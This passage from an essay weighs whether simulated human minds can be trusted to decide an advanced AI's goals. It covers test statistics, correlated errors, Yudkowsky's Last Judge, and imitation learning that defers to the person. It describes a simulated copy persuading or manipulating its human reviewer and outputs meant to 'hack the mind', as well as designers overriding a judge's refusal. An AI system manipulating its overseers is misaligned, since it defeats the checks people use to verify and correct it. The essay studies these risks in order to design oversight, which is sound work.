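An emulation would face some pressures that a chatbot doesn't. Suppose the copy runs a thousand times faster than Ruth, so that five centuries of its thought take six months. A sentence that takes her son five seconds to say would last 83 minutes for the copy, and a tester who checked on it once a week would see it once every 19 years of its life. The designers can pause the copy for each test and slow it down when the family calls. But an hour's call in each week of the copy's life would add up to 26,000 hours, or about nine years of eight-hour days for her sons.

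So the copy would lose most of the people who now correct Ruth and would probably spend its time with other emulations. If they were all copies of her, the group could reinforce its own habits, as two instances of Claude did. Copies of other people would help, but perhaps unevenly. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the partners' final replies were on average about 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. A mixed group might similarly end up near the views of whoever is hardest to persuade, even if that person doesn't have the best arguments.

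Age may be a limit too. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of emulations, or "ems". According to Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he argues that complex adaptive systems such as brains become inflexible over time. An em's mental functions would therefore grow more fragile as it gained experience, and it would eventually die.

Nobody has an old emulation to examine, so this is an inference from other systems. Human ageing is an uncertain guide because an old brain has lost cells and blood supply as well as gained experience, and an emulation needn't suffer those losses. But if experience itself causes the stiffness, better hardware won't prevent it, and five centuries is far longer than any human lifetime.

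An inflexible copy would do very well on most measures of drift because it would give the same answers every year. Testers might mistake this for fidelity, so they should also check that the copy can still learn. They can give a new, sound argument to both the current copy and a saved earlier version of it. If the argument persuades only the earlier version, the current copy may have stopped reflecting, unless it has since learned something that gives it a good reply.

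Designers could avoid both ageing and long drift by running copies in relay. Each copy would start from the state saved on the first day, read the previous copy's notes, think for 100 steps, add to the notes and stop. If each step preserved 99.9% of Ruth's original concern, no copy would fall below 90% of it. But the notes could still drift, because each copy might too readily trust inherited conclusions that read like its own. Each copy would also have only 100 steps to grow, and some of the changes Ruth hopes for, such as patience, may take longer and be impossible to pass on in writing.

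## Deciding whether to act on the result

Suppose Ruth's copy passes every check. It answers new questions as she does, keeps her anger and her concern for strangers, and shows no drift. After five simulated centuries, it reaches a conclusion about what an advanced AI should aim for. The designers then have to decide how much they can infer about that conclusion from the test results.

### What a clean record shows

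Call an answer a failure if Ruth would never give it, however often the testers asked her. If the copy fails on a fraction p of questions, its chance of passing n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record, the testers solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication and might conclude that it doesn't happen. To bring the copy's bound down to one in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 questions without a failure. At five a day, that would take Ruth more than 16 years. If the copy fails once, they need about 47,000 in total.

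Even one in 10,000 is a modest standard. If the copy makes one important judgement a day for 182,500 days, that rate allows about 18 bad judgements. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. By the same rule, demonstrating this through flying alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

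The questions also have to be independent. If the testers ask 100 questions about each of 300 evictions, and all the copy's answers about one eviction come from the same feeling, the testers have closer to 300 tests than 30,000, and the bound is 1%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that the bound should not be used to make a decision, because it leaves out everything else people know. In one example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The bound is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. But a doctor who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure it was less than five times as risky, should now estimate the next patient's risk at about 0.02%.

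Beyond their results, Ruth's testers also know that a fault may affect some subjects and not others, which is less comforting. Suppose they start with the beliefs in the second column below, then ask 3,000 everyday questions and see no failures. Bayes' rule gives their updated beliefs, shown in the third column.

| Possibility | Before the tests | After the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The copy is faithful | 80% | 88.4% |
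| It has a fault that shows in one everyday question in 1,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| It has a fault that shows only in questions about digital minds | 10% | 11.1% |

The tests have almost ruled out the fault that would show up on everyday questions. But the fault that wouldn't show up there is now slightly more likely than before, and testing more everyday questions won't change that. Yet people want the long deliberation mainly for questions such as those about digital minds.

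### Simulations built in different ways

The designers could run several simulations of Ruth and compare their verdicts. One might be an emulation from her brain scan, another an emulation built by a rival team with a different scanner, and a third an AI that predicts her conclusions without emulating her. If all three reach the same verdict, it is unlikely to be the result of a fault specific to one method.

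How much this helps depends on how far the simulations make the same mistakes. Let σ² be the variance of one simulation's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two. The average of n simulations then has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation ρ between the simulations' errors is 0.5, averaging 100 simulations leaves 50.5% of one simulation's error variance, about as much as averaging two independent simulations would. Averaging a million still leaves just over 50%.

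They may also look much more reliable than they are, because the spread among the simulations reflects only the errors they don't share. If the testers treated the hundred simulations as independent and estimated the error of the average from that spread, they would get about 0.07σ, a tenth of the real figure of 0.71σ.

Teams that work separately can still make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program, written independently by students at two universities, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. The teams simulating Ruth would have read the same neuroscience and might all leave out the same hormones. The testers can measure ρ on everyday questions, where they have her real answers, but not on questions about digital minds.

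Disagreement is more useful. As with copies run from one saved state, it tells the designers not to present either verdict as Ruth's.

### Steps that Ruth can follow

Yudkowsky treats a result as more distant the harder it would be to explain to the living person, and distance also depends on whether the extrapolation reached the result by firm steps. Between friends, he says, you may act on what a friend would want only as far as they would readily agree, and not if they have heard the argument and still disagree. He doesn't hold an AI to the same limit, but he would want a comprehensible reason before turning the world over to an incomprehensible wish. He would use medium-distance extrapolations to decide whether to trust long-distance ones.

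Ruth's designers could apply this by dividing the copy's reasoning into steps short enough for her to follow. She reads the first step, argues with it, and either accepts it or sends it back. If she accepts it, she has learned something, and the second step builds on it. By the end, a living person accepts the verdict for reasons she understands. A thousand steps at a week each would take her 19 years, so the copy would have to find a much shorter line of reasoning than the one it originally followed.

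The copy may persuade Ruth without informing her. It knows her mind well, and after five centuries of practice it may be able to make nearly anything sound right to her. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI acting on people's extrapolated wishes would hurt them if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning. Arbital warns that the simulated future might contain material that directly hacks the mind of anyone who looks at it.

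The testers can measure some of this. They could have the copy write half of its steps in favour of conclusions it rejects, without telling Ruth which half. If she accepts 90% of the genuine steps and 80% of the reversed ones, her acceptance raises the probability that a step is genuine only from 50% to 53%. If she accepts just 10% of the reversed ones, it raises the probability to 90%. But this test detects only persuasion that works for any conclusion. A lopsided selection of true facts might persuade her of one conclusion but not its opposite, so Ruth should also hear from someone whose job is to find what the copy left out.

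Small errors add up here as well. If each step Ruth accepts has a 1% chance of being bad, and the errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that 100 accepted steps are all good.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's Last Judge, whom he imagined as someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests enforcing this limit by putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else. The secrecy is meant to keep them from adjusting the AI until it produces a future they happen to like, since Yudkowsky would let them stop the AI but not steer it.

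He also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future at all, since he thought even a good future was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people today, as it would have horrified his Americans of 1800. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at the result, and are appalled that it contains no glorious deaths in combat. If they refuse on principle to look, a mistake in their design may turn their world into paperclips. A judge could be trusted to reject the paperclips. But if the outcome gives digital minds the vote and the judge is horrified, the copies might be damaged or they might be right.

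Designers are also tempted to try again after a refusal. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He thought designers should be extremely reluctant to make sixteen. The reason, according to Arbital, is that after a dozen attempts, the one that passes is probably the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

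A rough calculation supports them. Suppose one attempt in ten is sound, and the judge approves 90% of sound attempts and 5% of flawed ones. Then a third of the approved attempts are flawed. Designers who give up after three failed attempts have a 12% chance of launching a flawed AI, while those who allow sixteen have a 30% chance. The real figures would probably be worse, because after each rejection the designers would try to remove whatever they thought had caused it.

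One remedy for the judge's limited understanding is to extrapolate the judge too. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a LessWrong post, argues against this remedy. In its thought experiment, designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is. The resulting mind knows it did not come from a human, so it feels uneasy about overruling anything humans have started. It approves an AI that will hurt Steve. Steve doesn't object, because he doesn't understand the mistake. The AI has no reason to object either, because the designers' mistaken definitions determine its goal.

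The example is contrived, but judge and reflectors could easily share a flaw if the same people simulate both. Requiring the simulated judge to approve of the method that produced it could make this worse, because it would favour judges who can't see the method's flaws. Ruth's designers should therefore appoint a living judge, who will understand less but won't have been through the scanner, and agree in advance to obey a refusal. The post describes sensible people who fear a rival project, decide that a judge who keeps refusing must be malfunctioning, and launch anyway.

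### Treating warnings and instructions differently

Designers can require less confidence to heed a warning than to follow an instruction. Yudkowsky proposed being conservative about "yes" and listening carefully for "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

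The argument for treating instructions and warnings differently depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If following a correct instruction gains 1 and following a mistaken one loses 99, the designers should follow an instruction only when they are more than 99% confident that it is correct. If heeding a false warning loses 1 and ignoring a true one loses 99, they should heed a warning whenever they are more than 1% confident that it is true.

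Heeding a warning can sometimes do harm. A copy that had become timid might object to every new medicine, and people would die for lack of them. Nearly any instruction can also be phrased as a warning, such as "don't leave the stars unused". Yudkowsky reconsidered rules like these in the same paper because he worried they would make it too hard to move away from the programmers' first design. He demoted them to features of a world people might later choose to live in.

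It can also be hard to tell which assumption is the cautious one. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the 3/n rule when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. She was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If a doctor plays safe and uses 3/13,000 as the false-alarm rate, the chance that she has the disorder is about 2%. With the rate the three authors expected, it is about 5%. Assuming a higher false-alarm rate therefore makes it easier to dismiss a positive result from a sick child.

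Ruth's designers could make the same mistake. If they assume the highest failure rate their tests allow, they will be slow to follow the copy's instructions, which is prudent, but they will also be quick to dismiss its warnings. They also shouldn't be much reassured if the copy gives no warning, because a copy that had lost its compassion wouldn't warn them about cruelty.

### Asking the original when the models disagree

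A simulation could also hand the decision back to Ruth whenever its prediction of her choice is too uncertain. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns to act as a particular person would, in a world that never resets after a mistake. It starts with many possible models of that person and gives each one a weight, which it updates after each choice it observes her make. At each step it uses only the models with substantial weight. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of those models assigns, and takes the action with that probability. With the remaining probability, it hands the choice back to her.

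Suppose three models put Ruth's chance of appealing against an eviction at 90%, 80% and 70%, and her chance of dropping the case at 10%, 20% and 30%. The program appeals 70% of the time, drops the case 10% of the time, and asks Ruth the remaining 20%. If two models put her chance of saying that digital minds should vote at 95% and 5%, the program asks her 90% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the requests for help become rarer, though they may never stop, and that the correct model very probably stays among those the program uses. As long as it does, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge is also unlikely with the program in charge. This result would help Ruth's designers because it covers disasters that nobody thought to test for.

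The proofs need strong assumptions. One of the models must be exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often infeasible. The world must respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. The programmers must also set the cutoff for "substantial weight" well below the correct model's starting weight, but they can only guess what that starting weight is.

In a toy example with about half a million models, the program recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit. This is much better than the proofs guarantee. They give an upper bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. If every model starts with equal weight, that bound is around 10⁵⁰ for the toy example, but the sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length.

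In long reflection, the program would ask Ruth most often about the questions she is least able to answer. If she guesses, it learns to imitate her guesses. The method also aims to keep events close to what they would be if the present Ruth were in charge, but the designers wanted to know what a wiser Ruth would think. The method would work better alongside the short steps. The copy could proceed alone wherever every plausible model of Ruth accepts a step, and show her the other steps.

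### Leaving the reflection to living people

The most cautious way to use simulated people is to let them suggest arguments and have living people judge those arguments. A damaged copy can still find a sound argument, and a living person can assess it without trusting the copy. Yudkowsky wanted people to invent their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated selves. He warned that if they relied on asking, they might one day be told that asking was the only method they had left.

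This takes a great deal of time. Five hundred people could think for a year each, but that isn't the same as five centuries of each generation building on what the last one learned. If digital minds are suffering now, they will keep suffering while people think. Someone less careful may also build an AI in the meantime, and Christiano proposed delegating the philosophy because he feared a catastrophe was near.

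Living people drift too. In 20 years Ruth may be richer, more tired or less patient with tenants, and she may believe she has grown wiser. Her sons will reach their own conclusions from different starting points. Arbital mentions a more extreme possibility, that in a thousand years everyone might have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. Testers can restore a copy from a saved state or rerun it with the arguments in a different order, which they can't do with Ruth, but she still has clients and sons to correct her.

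The copies would still have some influence through their choice of arguments. A copy that lacked compassion might supply forty good arguments but omit every one that a compassionate person would have thought of. Ruth and her colleagues should therefore write their own list before they see the copy's. If half of their list concerns a theme that the copy's list omits, they have also learned something about the copy.

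### A verdict on digital minds

Suppose the copy concludes that the AI should stop people from deliberately causing digital minds pain, and that it should convert most of the solar system into computers running happy digital minds. People could later lift the ban on causing pain, but they couldn't undo the conversion.

The designers put the chance that the copy is faithful at 88%, as in the earlier table, and treat this as the chance that the verdict is sound. That is generous, since a faithful copy can be wrong. They value a sound ban and a sound conversion at 100 each. A mistaken ban would cost 20 and a mistaken conversion 1,000. They could also delay for ten years, at a cost of 10, to run another check that passes 95% of sound verdicts and 10% of unsound ones. For the conversion, the expected values are

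acting now: 0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 1,000 = −32

delaying: 0.88 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.12 × 0.10 × 1,000 − 10 ≈ 62

| | Act now | Delay and check | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on causing pain | 86 | 73 | 0 |
| Conversion of the solar system | −32 | 62 | 0 |

They should impose the ban at once and delay the conversion. With these values, acting on the conversion immediately makes sense only if their confidence is above 98%, and discarding it makes sense if their confidence is below 56%. If the conversion passes the extra check, their confidence rises to 98.6%, just enough to act on it.

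The value of delaying depends heavily on the extra check being different from the earlier ones. The designers might have Ruth and other volunteers study digital minds for the ten years, working through the copy's argument in short steps mixed with reversed ones, while a separate team builds a new emulation with a different scanner. If the designers only ran more copies from the same scan, the check might pass 60% of unsound verdicts instead of 10%, and the value of delaying would fall from 62 to about 2.

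The designers invented all these values, and the loss from a mistaken conversion is the hardest to defend, because estimating it requires some of the moral knowledge that the deliberation was supposed to provide. If they put the loss at 10,000, they should discard the conversion straight away, even at 88% confidence.

With the original values, they should also discard it if they find good evidence of a fault. Suppose they find that copies that spent the five centuries on astronomy and never read about digital minds also want the conversion. If this is six times as likely when the verdict is unsound as when it is sound, their confidence that the verdict is sound drops from 88% to 55%. They should then give up the conversion but keep the ban, which is worth imposing whenever that confidence is above 35%.
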